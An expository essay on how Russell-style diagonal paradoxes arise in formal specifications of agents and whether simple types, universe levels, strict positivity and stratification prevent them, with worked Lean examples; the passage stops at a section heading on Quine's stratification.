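# Do types or stratification keep formal specifications of agents free of self-reference paradoxes?

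## How a specification that speaks of all agents becomes contradictory

A formal specification of an agent is a set of axioms and definitions in a formal language that state what the agent is, can do or must do. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Logicians, game theorists and computer scientists write such specifications to prove things about how an agent behaves, for instance that it never starts a plan it believes will fail, or that it gives up control whenever someone entitled to ask for it does. Nearly every specification contains general sentences with phrases like "for every agent" or "for any plan". These phrases usually cover the specified agent itself and its own plans.

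A specification that speaks of all agents is usually harmless. In 1901, however, Bertrand Russell found that speaking of all sets in the same way leads to a contradiction, and his argument applies to agents almost unchanged. A contradictory specification is worse than a mistaken one because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so one can prove from it both that the agent gives up control and that it doesn't. Russell's best-known remedy was to give every expression a type, a label that fixes what the expression may apply to. A related remedy, stratification, assigns numbers to variables, predicates or whole theories to rule out certain kinds of self-dependence. People disagree about whether these remedies prevent contradictions for agents as they did for sets, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing exactly where the contradiction comes from.

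### One relation and three agents

Suppose a language has variables for agents and a single relation, A(a,b), meaning "a assists b". The only axiom is that every agent assists at least one agent, possibly itself.

Is this specification consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it? Nobody can go through all the proofs, since there are infinitely many. The usual method is to produce a model, a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Whatever follows from the axioms also holds in the model, and no sentence is both true and false there, so a single model settles the question. Three agents p, q and r will do:

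| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| p assists | yes | yes | no |
| q assists | no | no | yes |
| r assists | yes | no | yes |

Every row has a "yes" in it, so the axiom holds and the specification is consistent.

Now add a second sentence: some agent assists exactly those agents that do not assist themselves. In symbols,

∃a ∀b (A(a,b) ↔ ¬A(b,b)).

It reads like a reasonable job description. Call the agent who holds the job h. For any agent b, h assists b if and only if b does not assist itself. But h is an agent too, so we may put h for b:

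A(h,h) ↔ ¬A(h,h).

Suppose h assists itself. Then, by the equivalence, it does not. So h does not assist itself. But then h is one of the agents that h assists, so it does assist itself. This reasoning never assumes that h must either assist itself or not, so dropping the law of excluded middle does not remove the contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* notes that the contradiction is a problem even for systems weaker than classical logic.

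Replacing "assists" with "trusts", "supervises" or "predicts" changes no other part of the derivation. The encyclopedia entry gives the general fact as a theorem of pure logic: for any relation F, there is no y such that every x bears F to y if and only if x does not bear F to itself.

### An impossible agent or a broken specification

A famous illustration of the same reasoning is the village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. Yanofsky's solution in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* is that the village "does not really exist", since nothing fits the description even though it looks fine.

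The agent h can be just as harmless. If no axiom guarantees that such an agent exists, the argument above just proves that none does, and the specification remains as consistent as before. In the table, q is the only agent that doesn't assist itself, so h would need a row with a "yes" under q alone, and there is no such row.

Things are different if the specification contains an existence axiom, an axiom by which every condition of some kind has an agent (or a plan, a goal, a set) to match it. Imagine a platform on which anyone can commission a helper for any clientele they can describe. Its designer might write, for every condition φ(b) that the language can state:

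∃a ∀b (A(a,b) ↔ φ(b)).

The language can express the condition "b does not assist itself", so the axiom guarantees that h exists, and the specification therefore has no model. The designer cannot repair it by adding a clause that rules out h, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem.

Early set theory was in this situation. It relied on an axiom now called comprehension, by which every condition φ(x) has a set whose members are exactly the things that satisfy φ. Let φ(x) be "x is not a member of x". Comprehension then yields the set R of all sets that are not members of themselves, and we get Russell's paradox, in which R is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Logicians state comprehension with the restriction that φ may not mention the set it defines, since otherwise "x is not a member of y", where y is that set, would give a contradiction at once. This restriction does not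 block Russell's paradox, because the condition "x is not a member of x" does not mention R.

An axiom can imply that certain objects exist without looking like an existence axiom. Basic Law V, in Gottlob Frege's system for arithmetic, looks like a criterion of identity: the extension of one concept is the same as the extension of another if and only if the two concepts agree on every argument. Frege had not adopted comprehension as an axiom, but it follows from this law, given that every concept in his system has an extension and that the extension is itself an object to which concepts apply. Russell's letter of June 1902 showed that the system was inconsistent while its second volume was in press. According to the encyclopedia entry, Terence Parsons proved in 1987 that the first-order version of Law V, where the language cannot quantify over concepts, is consistent and has a model in the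 natural numbers. So whether what looks like the same law leads to a contradiction depends on what else the language can express.

A specification of agents can easily become contradictory in the same way as Frege's system. Suppose it identifies agents with their policies: a policy is a function that answers yes or no to each agent, every condition on agents gives a policy, every policy belongs to an agent, and agents with different policies are different agents. Then some agent must have the policy of answering yes to exactly those agents whose own policies answer no to them. That agent is h again, and its policy answers yes to h exactly when it answers no to h.

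Yanofsky remarks that people find it more disheartening to hear that a collection does not form a set than that the village in the barber paradox does not exist. The difference is reasonable, because no axiom ever guaranteed the village. Much of the argument about whether agents need typed logics depends on this point. It is easy to describe an impossible agent, plan or belief, but the description is an objection to a specification only if an axiom guarantees that the thing exists.

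### More goals than agents

Cantor's theorem, which led Russell to his paradox, limits how much an existence axiom can require. Let a goal be a set of agents, those whose interests the goal's holder means to serve, and let each agent have one goal. With three agents there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible goals, since each agent is either in the set or not. The three agents can hold at most three of these goals, so at least five have no one to pursue them.

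When there are infinitely many agents, counting of this kind proves nothing, since there are infinitely many goals as well and it's conceivable that they match up. Cantor's diagonal argument covers both cases. Write g(a) for the goal of agent a, and let D be the set of all agents that lie outside their own goal:

D = {a : a ∉ g(a)}.

D is a set of agents, hence a goal. If some agent d had this goal, then g(d) would be D. But d is in D if and only if d is not in g(d), so d would be in D if and only if it was not in D. This is a contradiction, so no agent has the goal D. In the table above, each row gives an agent's goal: {p, q} for p, {r} for q and {p, r} for r. Only q is outside its own goal, so D = {q}. D reverses the entries on the table's diagonal, so it differs from p's goal over p, from q's over q and from r's over r. Every agent can still be given a different goal, the set containing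 only that agent, so there are strictly more goals than agents, however many agents there are.

The weaker axiom that every describable goal has a holder is also contradictory if descriptions may mention who holds what. Far fewer sets of agents can be described than exist, but D is one of them. Its description, "the agents outside their own goal", is short and uses only the relation between agents and goals that the specification already has.

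Russell's paradox follows if the specification counts teams as agents and lets any collection of agents form a team. Every set of agents is then itself an agent, and we can let each team's goal be the team itself. D becomes the team of all teams that are not members of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) makes the same substitution for the set of all sets, which turns Cantor's proof line by line into the derivation of Russell's paradox. Russell found the paradox in roughly this way. By his own account, he had applied Cantor's reasoning to a supposed class of all imaginable objects.

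### The plan to choose a plan

Plans give rise to a contradiction that looks rather different. William Zwicker, a mathematician at Union College, devised it in 1987 for games. In his hypergame, the first player picks any game that must end after finitely many moves, the second player makes the opening move in the chosen game, and the two play it out. The version for a single agent is this plan, H:

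*Choose any plan that always terminates, then carry it out.*

The plan H is to choose any plan that always terminates and then carry it out. H always terminates, because the chosen plan ends after finitely many steps and H adds only the step of choosing it. The agent may therefore choose H itself. Carrying out H then requires another choice, and the agent may choose H again, and so on forever. So H does not always terminate, which contradicts the earlier conclusion that it does.

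Zwicker found that many of his students and colleagues thought the matter closed once they spotted the endless run, and he had to persuade them otherwise. Futility Closet's *The Hypergame Paradox* (2013) quotes him as saying that a mathematician cannot drop a proof just because a counterexample has turned up. The proof that H terminates seems sound, and if nobody can find its flaw, other proofs are suspect too.

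Hughes (2008), in *Hypergames and full completeness for system F*, classes the puzzle as a hereditary form of Russell's paradox. A set is well-founded if no endless sequence starts with it and passes each time to a member of the previous set. Dmitry Mirimanoff raised the question of whether the set of all well-founded sets is itself well-founded, and both answers lead to a contradiction, just as they do for H. Hughes calls both paradoxes illusory, merely the result of having no formal definition of "set" or "game". This is partly right, but a formal definition does not remove the problem by itself, because the outcome depends on which plans the definition includes. If it fixes the collection of plans before anyone formulates H, and H chooses from that collection, then the argument proves that H is not in the collection. H is then a new plan that always terminates, and one can add it to the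 collection and define a further plan that chooses from the larger one. If the specification instead has an axiom that every procedure one can describe is already among the plans, the axiom is contradictory. An agent that keeps a library of plans, one of which is "look through the library for a suitable plan and follow it", can be specified in either way.

Choosing does not cause the contradiction, since Hughes's own paper uses games in which a whole game can be a move to build a working model of system F, a typed language for programs with quantification over types.

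### The common form

In 1969 William Lawvere showed that the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are all cases of one small theorem. His paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (reprinted with a new commentary as Lawvere 2006), uses category theory, an abstract account of mathematical structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates the theorem with ordinary sets and functions, which is enough here.

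Let T be a collection of things and Y a collection of values. Let f be a table that gives a value f(t,s) in Y for any two things t and s in T. Say that s *represents* a function g from T to Y if g(t) = f(t,s) for every t, so that g is simply the column of the table under s. A fixed point of an operation α on Y is a value that α leaves unchanged. The theorem is:

*If every function from T to Y has something in T that represents it, then every operation on Y has a fixed point.*

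The proof starts with any operation α and defines g(t) = α(f(t,t)). By assumption, some s in T represents g, so g(s) = f(s,s). The definition of g also gives g(s) = α(f(s,s)). Therefore α(f(s,s)) = f(s,s), which means f(s,s) is a fixed point of α.

The diagonal arguments use the theorem backwards. Let Y contain the two truth values, and let α be negation, which swaps them and so has no fixed point. Then some function from T to Y has nothing to represent it, and the proof even tells us which one. If T is the agents and f(b,a) is the truth value of "a assists b", the function left over picks out the agents that do not assist themselves. Put "b belongs to the goal of a" in the table instead and the result is Cantor's theorem; put membership between sets and it is the core of Russell's argument. (The hypergame does not drop out so directly, because its contradiction runs down an endless chain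 instead of along the diagonal.)

Lawvere recalls in his commentary that many people were puzzled that Russell could rename Cantor's theorem a paradox. Yanofsky's version of the theorem explains how, by showing that the table always misses some function. He argues that this alone is a limitation, not a paradox. A contradiction arises when someone also stipulates that the table includes every function.

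A table that misses nothing does not always lead to a contradiction. In the untyped lambda calculus, a notation for functions, any function can take any function as input, including itself. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives the calculus as an example of the theorem applied in the forward direction. The calculus has fixed-point combinators, which are expressions that produce a fixed point for any function they are given. The conclusion that every function has a fixed point is true there, and useful to programmers.

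The proof also requires some way to copy a thing and apply the copy to the original, because it uses t twice, in f(t,t). Lawvere needed little more than the ability to form pairs. *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) notes that even less suffices, and extends the argument from one agent to two agents with beliefs about each other. *The No Barber Principle* (2026) looks at settings where copying and self-application are unavailable, so nobody can derive the contradiction inside them. It argues from the structure of the proof and leaves a rigorous treatment in category theory to later work, so for now it is better evidence that copying matters than that doing without copying is practical.

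### Where one can intervene

Types can restrict the language so that nobody can state the troublesome condition. They make certain self-applications ill-formed, so that an expression such as "x is a member of x" is not a formula at all. Forbidding only A(b,b), with the same variable in both places, is not enough. Consider the condition that b exchanges assistance with nobody, that is, there is no c such that b assists c and c assists b. This condition does not contain the forbidden expression. Let h assist exactly the agents that meet it. If h exchanged assistance with some c, then c would fail the condition, and h would not assist c. So h exchanges assistance with nobody and meets the condition. But then h assists itself, which is an exchange of assistance with h, a contradiction. One can build longer loops the same way. In 1985 Stephen Yablo even found a paradox with no loop, in an infinite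 sequence of sentences each of which states that all the later ones are untrue.

One can keep the language and restrict the existence axioms, as Ernst Zermelo's set theory of 1908 did by replacing comprehension with the axiom of separation. Given a set S and a condition, this axiom provides a set of exactly those members of S that satisfy the condition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* shows that Russell's condition then becomes harmless, since the members of S that are not members of themselves form a set that is not in S. The counterpart for agents is that, for any agent c and any condition, some agent assists exactly those of c's clients who meet the condition. If the condition is "does not assist itself", the earlier argument shows only that the resulting agent, h, is not a client of c. Since c could be any agent, it follows that no agent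 assists everybody, which may be unwelcome to the designer of the helper platform but is not a contradiction.

The restricted axiom has a trivial model, in which a single agent assists nobody. The model shows that the axiom is consistent, but a model need not resemble the agents the designer had in mind. Consistency is also hard to prove for strong theories. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard descendant of Zermelo's system, avoids all the known paradoxes, and mathematicians believe it is consistent, but no simple proof of that is known.

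A milder restriction lets the existence axiom cover every condition that does not mention assisting. Suppose the rest of the specification does not mention assisting either, and has a model with agents 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. Conditions are finite strings of symbols, so we can number the ones the axiom covers in the same way and let each agent assist whoever meets the condition with its number. Every condition the axiom covers then has its helper, and the axiom does not cover "does not assist itself" because that condition mentions assisting.

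Another option is to restrict what "all" and "any" range over. "Choose any plan that was in the library this morning" causes no trouble if the plan containing those words was added this afternoon. Similarly, one might say that h assists exactly those *other* agents that do not assist themselves. This sentence is consistent on its own, since p fits the description if we change the table so that p assists only q. But the general axiom that for every set of agents there is one who assists exactly the other agents in the set still fails for our three agents. Each agent now matches two sets, one with itself and one without, so three agents match at most six of the eight sets.

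Finally, one can change the logic. Giving up excluded middle does not help, as we saw, and adding a third truth value does not help in general either. Yanofsky considers the values true, meaningless and false, with an operation that sends true to false and the other two to true. This operation has no fixed point, so if the language can express it, the same argument still produces a contradiction. Abramsky and Zvesper explain why logics without negation do better. If the truth values are ordered as a complete lattice and every expressible operation preserves that order, then each of these operations has a fixed point, and Lawvere's theorem no longer leads to a contradiction.

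The most radical change is to accept the contradiction. Dialetheists, most famously Graham Priest, hold that some sentences are both true and false, and they use logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Curry's paradox shows that this is not enough on its own. For any sentence F, such as "every agent is trustworthy", the existence axiom supplies an agent h that assists exactly those agents b for which "if b assists itself, then F" holds. Suppose that h assists itself. Then h meets the condition, so if h assists itself, then F. Using the supposition again, we get F. This proves, without any supposition, that if h assists itself, then F. So h meets the condition and does assist itself, and F follows. The argument uses no negation and works for any F. Blocking it requires giving up some principle about "if". One candidate is the principle that lets the argument use the same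 supposition twice, which is again a kind of copying.

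## The case for writing specifications in a typed logic

Supporters of typed logics blame contradictory specifications on languages that are too expressive. They would rather fix the language once than search every new specification for a hidden diagonal argument. They can point to a short consistency proof for the simplest typed logic, and to decades of experience with richer ones in proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs.

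### Simple types

Russell's 1908 theory of types was ramified, meaning that it ranked properties both by what they apply to and by what their definitions quantify over. Cocchiarella (1998), in *Theory of types*, calls such a hierarchy two-dimensional. In the 1920s Leon Chwistek and Frank Ramsey proposed dropping the second ranking. The result was simple type theory, also called higher-order logic (HOL). Church (1940), in *A Formulation of the Simple Theory of Types*, gave it the form that logicians and verification engineers still use.

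The theory starts from a type ι of individuals and a type o of truth values. If α and β are types, then α → β is the type of functions from α to β, and there are no other types, unless the author adds further basic ones next to ι. (Church wrote function types without the arrow and in the opposite order.) A set of individuals has type ι → o, because it amounts to a function that gives "true" or "false" for each individual. A set of such sets has type (ι → o) → o. Three rules determine which strings of symbols are expressions:

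- A variable or constant of type α is an expression of type α.
- If f has type α → β and a has type α, then f(a) is an expression of type β.
- If x is a variable of type α and M has type β, then λx.M, the function that takes x to M, is an expression of type α → β.

Sentences are the expressions of type o. Negation is a constant of type o → o, and the other connectives and the quantifiers have types too.

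Without types, the predicate "does not apply to itself" can be written as R = λx.¬x(x). Applying R to itself gives R(R) = ¬R(R), so substitution alone produces a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory* (2006) uses the same example to show what types are for. With types, x must have some type α. In x(x), the first x is a function and the second is its argument, so the rule for application requires α to be the same type as α → β, for some β. But types are finite expressions, and α → β is longer than α because it contains all of α plus an arrow, so the two can't be the same. Therefore x(x) is not a well-formed expression, whatever type x has, and neither is R.

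Counting symbols also rules out longer loops. If x(y) and y(x) were both expressions, y would have some type α and x the type α → β, and then α would have to be (α → β) → γ, which is longer than α. Miwa and Inoué (2026) stress in *A New Overture to Classical Simple Type Theory* that x(x) is ill-formed rather than merely false. This matters because a false sentence has a true negation, which could be used in a further argument, whereas an ill-formed string has no negation.

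The specification discussed earlier became contradictory because it identified agents with their policies. Simple type theory gives them different types. An agent is an individual, of type ι, and a policy, which assigns yes or no to each agent, has type ι → o. A policy is therefore not an agent and cannot be applied to itself. Comprehension still holds in full, since for every condition φ(b) the expression λb.φ(b) denotes the set of agents that meet it. Even "b does not assist itself" defines a set, because "assists" relates two individuals, and the two may be the same. But that set is not an individual, so it can neither assist nor be assisted.

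Simple types still let an author write "for every agent" and include the agent that the specification describes. A property may even quantify over all properties of its own type. The encyclopedia formalizes "Napoleon has all the properties which all great generals have". Having all those properties is itself a property of individuals, so the quantifier that defines it also ranges over it. Simple types allow this circularity, although ramified types forbid it.

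Plans work in much the same way. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Sheila must take an ostrich and a cheetah to her farm without ever leaving the two alone together. If τ is the type of moments and σ the type of states, her plan is a function from moments to states, of type τ → σ. A rule that selects a plan from a set of plans has type ((τ → σ) → o) → (τ → σ). The rule is not itself a plan, so it can't select itself, and the hypergame plan has no counterpart here.

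### A model with two agents

Simple type theory has a consistency proof that needs only finite arithmetic. The proof rules out all paradoxes, while blocking the known ones does not show that there are no others.

Let ι contain just two agents, p and q, let o contain the two truth values, and let α → β contain every function from α to β. If α has m elements and β has n, there are nᵐ such functions. A set of agents is a function from ι to o, so there are 2² = 4 of them: the empty set, {p}, {q} and {p, q}. There are 2⁴ = 16 sets of those sets, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets one type further up. Every type is finite, and each is complete before we use it to build a longer one.

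Every expression now denotes an element of its type. The model contains all functions between any two types, so λx.M always denotes one of them, which makes comprehension true. The axioms for the connectives and quantifiers also hold. The axiom of choice holds because one can pick a member from each of finitely many sets by listing the picks. The rules of inference preserve truth, so the theory is consistent.

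This proof leaves out two of Church's axioms, which together act as an *axiom of infinity*. The first is that there are at least two individuals, and the second is that different natural numbers have different successors. Church defines the number n as the operation of applying a function n times. With two agents, there are only four functions from agents to agents: one maps each agent to itself, one swaps them, and two send both to the same agent. Applying any of these three times has the same effect as applying it once, so in our model the number 3 is the number 1. This means that 0 and 2, which are different numbers in the model, have the same successor, so the second axiom fails.

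A specification can work within this limit if it fixes the number of agents, steps and messages in advance, but not if it counts steps without an upper bound. According to the encyclopedia, proving the usual laws of the natural numbers in type theory requires an axiom of infinity, which rules out finite models. The obvious model has the natural numbers as its individuals, then all sets of numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on. Few mathematicians doubt that this model exists, but the argument for consistency now depends on believing in infinite sets rather than on arithmetic. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory also cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, a problem that comes up again later for provers that reason about themselves.

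### Universes, and a plan that chooses plans

Simple type theory cannot quantify over types, so it has no sentence that begins "for any type of agent". The proof assistants Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) use *dependent type theory*, in which a type can depend on values, as in "plans of at most n steps", and functions can take types as arguments. Propositions are also types, and an element of a proposition is a proof of it. A false proposition should therefore be an empty type, and the theory is consistent if nobody can construct an element of the empty type.

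If types are themselves objects in a theory, they need types too. A universe is a type whose members are types. Lean has a series of universes, in which Type 0 contains ordinary types such as the natural numbers, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on. In *Stratified Type Theory*, Chan and Weirich call such a hierarchy a rudimentary ingredient of many proof assistants and explain that a universe that contained itself would make the theory inconsistent.

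Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 had a single type of all types, which included itself. In 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction in a related typed calculus, System U, and logicians realized that the same argument refutes Martin-Löf's theory. Girard adapted Cesare Burali-Forti's paradox, which concerns the ordering of all well-orderings. Russell's derivation does not carry over directly, because "A has type B" is something that a checker verifies, not a sentence that one can negate inside the theory. In 1995 Antonius Hurkens found a much shorter version of Girard's proof. It builds a function that accepts any type as an argument and then has to apply that function to its own type.

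The hypergame gives an easier route to the same conclusion if one also has *inductive types*, whose elements all come from listed constructors. Define plans by a single constructor:

```
inductive Plan where
  | mk (Options : Type) (next : Options → Plan)
```

A plan consists of a type of options and, for each option, a plan for what remains. A finished plan has no options. Every plan terminates, even if some steps offer infinitely many options. This follows by induction, because a plan terminates if all the plans that could remain after its first choice terminate.

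Now suppose that Type contains all types, Plan included. Then we may take Plan itself as the type of options and write

H = mk Plan (λp. p).

The plan H is to choose any plan and carry it out. By the theorem just proved, H terminates. But H is one of its own options, and an agent that keeps choosing it never finishes, so we have proved a falsehood in a few lines. Thierry Coquand published a paradox built from trees of this kind in 1992.

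With numbered universes the definition of H fails at a precise point. The word "Type" in the definition of Plan stands for Type 0. Since a plan may contain any type in Type 0, the type Plan belongs to Type 1, and it isn't available as a type of options. An author who wants a plan for choosing plans must define a second type, Plan₁, whose options may come from Type 1. Writing Plan₀ for the first type, and lift for the function that copies a plan from Plan₀ into Plan₁ with the same options at every step, we get

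H₁ = mk₁ Plan₀ (λp. lift p).

H₁, which chooses any plan of level 0 and carries it out, is a good plan of level 1. It terminates and is not one of its own options. An agent needs a plan of level 2 to choose among plans like H₁. This repair was already apparent from the hypergame, but now the checker enforces it, so the author doesn't have to remember it.

Lean's theory includes the natural numbers and an infinite series of universes, so nobody can prove its consistency by counting functions over two agents. The known proofs for theories of this strength interpret the universes as sets so large that the usual axioms of set theory do not prove they exist. Set theorists use such sets routinely, but the evidence for consistency is weaker than it is for simple types.

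### An agent built from a condition on agents

Levels are not enough by themselves. Suppose an author wants the agents in a specification to be nothing but their policies, and writes in Lean:

```
inductive Agent where
  | mk (policy : Agent → Prop)
```

Prop is the type of propositions, so a policy is a condition on agents, and the constructor turns each such condition into an agent. Lean rejects this definition because it violates *strict positivity*, although it breaks no rule about universes. Strict positivity allows an inductive type to occur in the argument types of its own constructors, but never to the left of an arrow. Plan is allowed because its argument "next" has type Options → Plan, with Plan on the right, whereas the argument in Agent has type Agent → Prop, with Agent on the left.

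The rule follows from how an inductive definition builds its elements in stages, with each use of a constructor drawing on elements from earlier stages. A plan can be built after the plans it leads to, but a constructor that takes a condition on *all* agents needs the complete collection of agents before it adds another one.

If Lean accepted the definition, a contradiction would follow in four steps.

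1. Every agent has the form mk f for exactly one f, so we can recover the policy. Let ans(mk f) = f. For an agent a, ans(a) is then a condition on agents.
2. Let r(a) = ¬ans(a)(a). This is a condition on agents too, of type Agent → Prop.
3. Let h = mk r. This is an agent.
4. Then ans(h)(h) = r(h) = ¬ans(h)(h).

So ans(h)(h) holds exactly when it does not, the same contradiction as with A(h,h) in the previous section.

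Every expression in these steps is well typed. No function is applied to itself, since ans(a) is applied to a, which is an agent. But the constructor and ans together bring self-application back, because the constructor encodes a function on agents as an agent and ans recovers the function. They amount to an axiom that every condition on agents has a matching agent and that different conditions have different agents, which Cantor's theorem rules out.

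Allowing the type to the left of *two* arrows would still lead to a contradiction. Suppose an agent is a condition on policies, so that mk takes an argument of type (Agent → Prop) → Prop. For any policy f, let i(f) be the agent whose condition is "being the policy f". Different policies give different agents. Now let P₀(x) hold if there is a policy f with x = i(f) and ¬f(x). Then P₀ holds of i(P₀) if and only if it doesn't. P₀ is nearly the predicate that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Type Theory* uses to derive Russell's contradiction in Frege's system, with i in place of Frege's extensions. The entry adds that the predicate quantifies over all predicates, including itself, and that Frege's system becomes consistent without such quantification. Lean's Prop allows such quantification, so Lean needs the strict rule.

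Authors can work around the restriction. They can let an agent contain a finite list of other agents, which gives trees of agents and no paradox. They can use a type of plain names for agents and a separate relation that records which agent's policy accepts which name, as in the tables of the previous section. Or they can define agents of level 1 whose policies are conditions on agents of level 0. In each case they give up the guarantee that every condition on agents is the policy of one of those same agents.

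Lean and Rocq also check that recursive functions terminate. Without this check, a function that calls itself forever could "prove" any proposition without ever returning a proof. Chan and Weirich call the checks for positivity and termination orthogonal to their levels. Levels alone would not block the four-step argument above, because the whole argument stays at one level.

### What the levels cost

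The most common complaint about types is that they make people write the same thing several times. The problem goes back to Church's theory, which has a separate copy of the natural numbers over each type, so Church had to define a function that translates a number from one copy to the next. In Lean, every theorem about plans of level 0 would need a new proof for level 1.

The usual answer is universe polymorphism, which lets an author define Plan once for an arbitrary level u and then use it at any level. The checker also infers most levels, so users write "Type" and rarely see a number. Chan and Weirich grant that this works but say errors about levels can be painful to track down. They also give examples where the number of levels and the checking time grow exponentially in Rocq and Lean, though they admit these examples are artificial.

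Chan and Weirich's own system, StraTT, replaces the series of universes with one universe, which has itself as its type, and attaches the levels to judgements. A judgement states that a term has a type *at level k*. The main restriction applies to dependent functions, whose result type may mention the argument. A dependent function at level k accepts arguments only from a fixed level below k. A function that accepts any type of level 0 has a type of its own at level 1, so it cannot take that type as an argument, as Girard's and Hurkens's proofs require. The function's type must record the argument's level because StraTT permits raising a function from level 1 to level 2, and without the record one could then apply the function to its own type at level 1. To reuse a definition at higher levels, one can add the same number to all its levels.

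The evidence for StraTT differs between its parts:

| Part of StraTT | What it contains | What Chan and Weirich establish |
|---|---|---|
| subStraTT | dependent functions with arguments from lower levels, and upward shifts of definitions | consistency, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Agda |
| full StraTT | also "floating" functions, whose argument may have the same level as the function | type safety, with a proof checked in Rocq; consistency is a conjecture |
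| prototype checker | also data types and inference of levels | four known paradoxes fail to type-check |

The Agda proof omits shifts and named definitions, which is harmless because one can replace each name with its definition. But subStraTT on its own is too strict to use comfortably. Rocq accepts a definition that applies an identity function to itself at suitable levels, while the corresponding definition fails in subStraTT because the inner function is at level 2 and the outer one accepts only arguments from level 1. Floating functions fix this, but the consistency proof cannot handle them. When a floating function moves to a higher level, it accepts arguments from that level, and the proof would have to bring those arguments back down.

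Chan and Weirich firmly believe that the full system is consistent, but their evidence is limited. Type safety guarantees that a well-typed program never gets stuck in a meaningless state, but an inconsistent theory can also be type-safe. Four paradoxes (Burali-Forti's, Russell's, Hurkens's and one by John Reynolds) do fail in the system, which shows that the levels block the known routes to inconsistency. Each fails at a point where something of a higher level would have to fit into a lower one. Chan and Weirich see no compelling reason for existing proof assistants to switch to StraTT. For someone specifying agents today, StraTT is best taken as a sign that a rising series of universes isn't the only way to keep types from containing themselves.

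### Agents in typed provers

The Agent Manifesto Project has written a Lean 4 specification of AI agents and the people who supervise them. It reports 55 axioms, 488 theorems and no use of "sorry", which Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. An agent is a record with four fields: a name, a role (human, worker or verifier), a context window and an optional current session. No field is a function on agents, so the positivity problem does not arise. Relations between agents, such as "a shares internal state with b", are declared separately from this record.

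Some of the specification's types rule out invalid states. A context window, the amount of information that an agent can process at once, consists of a capacity, an amount in use, and proofs that the capacity is positive and that the amount in use does not exceed it. Nobody can define a context window that is more than full, because the second proof would be missing. An earlier version of the specification stated this limit as an axiom. The type is the better choice because, once Lean has accepted it, it can't conflict with the remaining axioms in the way another axiom might. The guarantee covers only context windows as the specification describes them and doesn't ensure that a running program keeps to its limit.

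*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses types differently, in an architecture for agents that run on large language models. Each agent has access to only its own slice of a shared state and can only propose changes. A meta-agent, which is a checking procedure rather than a language model, tests each proposed new state against a list of invariants, rules that must hold at all times, and commits the change only if all of them hold. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and one agent proposes spending $45,000 and another $60,000. Each proposal is within budget, but together they total $105,000. The meta-agent checks them one at a time and rejects whichever comes second.

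The paper's main theorem states that if the initial state satisfies the invariants, so does every state the system can reach, whatever the language models propose. The proof is by induction over the steps, and it works because only the meta-agent can change the shared state and it checks the invariants before every change. Further results state that each decision adds exactly one entry to a log that nobody can alter, that agents see and affect only their own slices, and that well-typed programs in the system are type safe. Sterling reports that about 90% of the formal proof appendix is LLM-generated and that earlier versions of some proofs contained errors. The informal argument alone makes the main theorem plausible, but the other results would benefit from checking in a proof assistant.

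None of these results concerns self-reference, and the theorem would be a poor argument that types prevent paradoxes, but the design does avoid them. An invariant is a function that takes a state and returns "pass", "reject" or "escalate" (to a human). It has no access to the proposal or to the meta-agent's verdict, so nobody can write an invariant that passes exactly the states the meta-agent rejects. If someone declares two invariants that no state can satisfy together, no initial state meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem never applies. This makes the system useless, but it doesn't make everything provable in the logic. Sterling also excludes badly chosen invariants from the guarantee, and a human with the final say may commit a state that breaks an invariant.

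### Definitions and added axioms

The consistency proofs above still hold when definitions are added to the language. A definition names an expression that the language already has. Replacing the name with the expression throughout a proof removes the definition, so if a definition led to a contradiction, the language would already be contradictory without it. The Agent Manifesto Project makes the same claim for its type definitions, which it calls conservative extensions, meaning that adding them makes no new statements in the original language provable.

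An added axiom has no such protection. The helper platform of the previous section is easy to specify in Lean:

```
axiom Agent : Type
axiom Assists : Agent → Agent → Prop
axiom helper : ∀ φ : Agent → Prop, ∃ a, ∀ b, Assists a b ↔ φ b
```

Every line is well typed. The levels are in order, and strict positivity is not at issue because there is no constructor. Yet the last axiom is the same contradictory existence axiom as before, and if φ is "b does not assist itself", Lean will accept a proof of a falsehood. Types prevent a function from applying to itself but still allow a relation to hold between an agent and itself. They need to allow this because a specification must be able to state that an agent assists, trusts or modifies itself.

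The 55 axioms of the Agent Manifesto Project are in the same position. The absence of "sorry" shows that the theorems follow from these axioms and Lean's own, but they would also follow if the axioms were contradictory. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, but the list doesn't show whether those axioms are consistent. To show that, someone has to build a model by defining particular agents and proving that all the axioms hold for them.

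In Lean, an author can make assumptions more safely by defining a record type instead of declaring axioms. Each record contains a type of agents, a relation on it and proofs of the desired assumptions, and the author proves theorems about every record of that type. Contradictory assumptions make the record type empty but don't affect proofs about anything else. A single example of such a record shows that the assumptions are consistent, provided Lean is. The table of p, q and r is such an example for the axiom that every agent assists somebody, but no example exists for the helper axiom.

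## Stratified sets and stratified rules

In a typed logic, an agent and a set of agents are different kinds of thing, and no sentence can treat one as the other. Some specifications need to treat a set of agents as an agent. A team may act, hold goals and join other teams, and the author may want to refer to the team of all agents. Stratification is a lighter safeguard that allows this. Variables carry no types, and "x is a member of x" is an ordinary formula. Stratification restricts just the existence axiom, under which a condition defines a set only if one could give types to its variables.

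### Quine's numbering test

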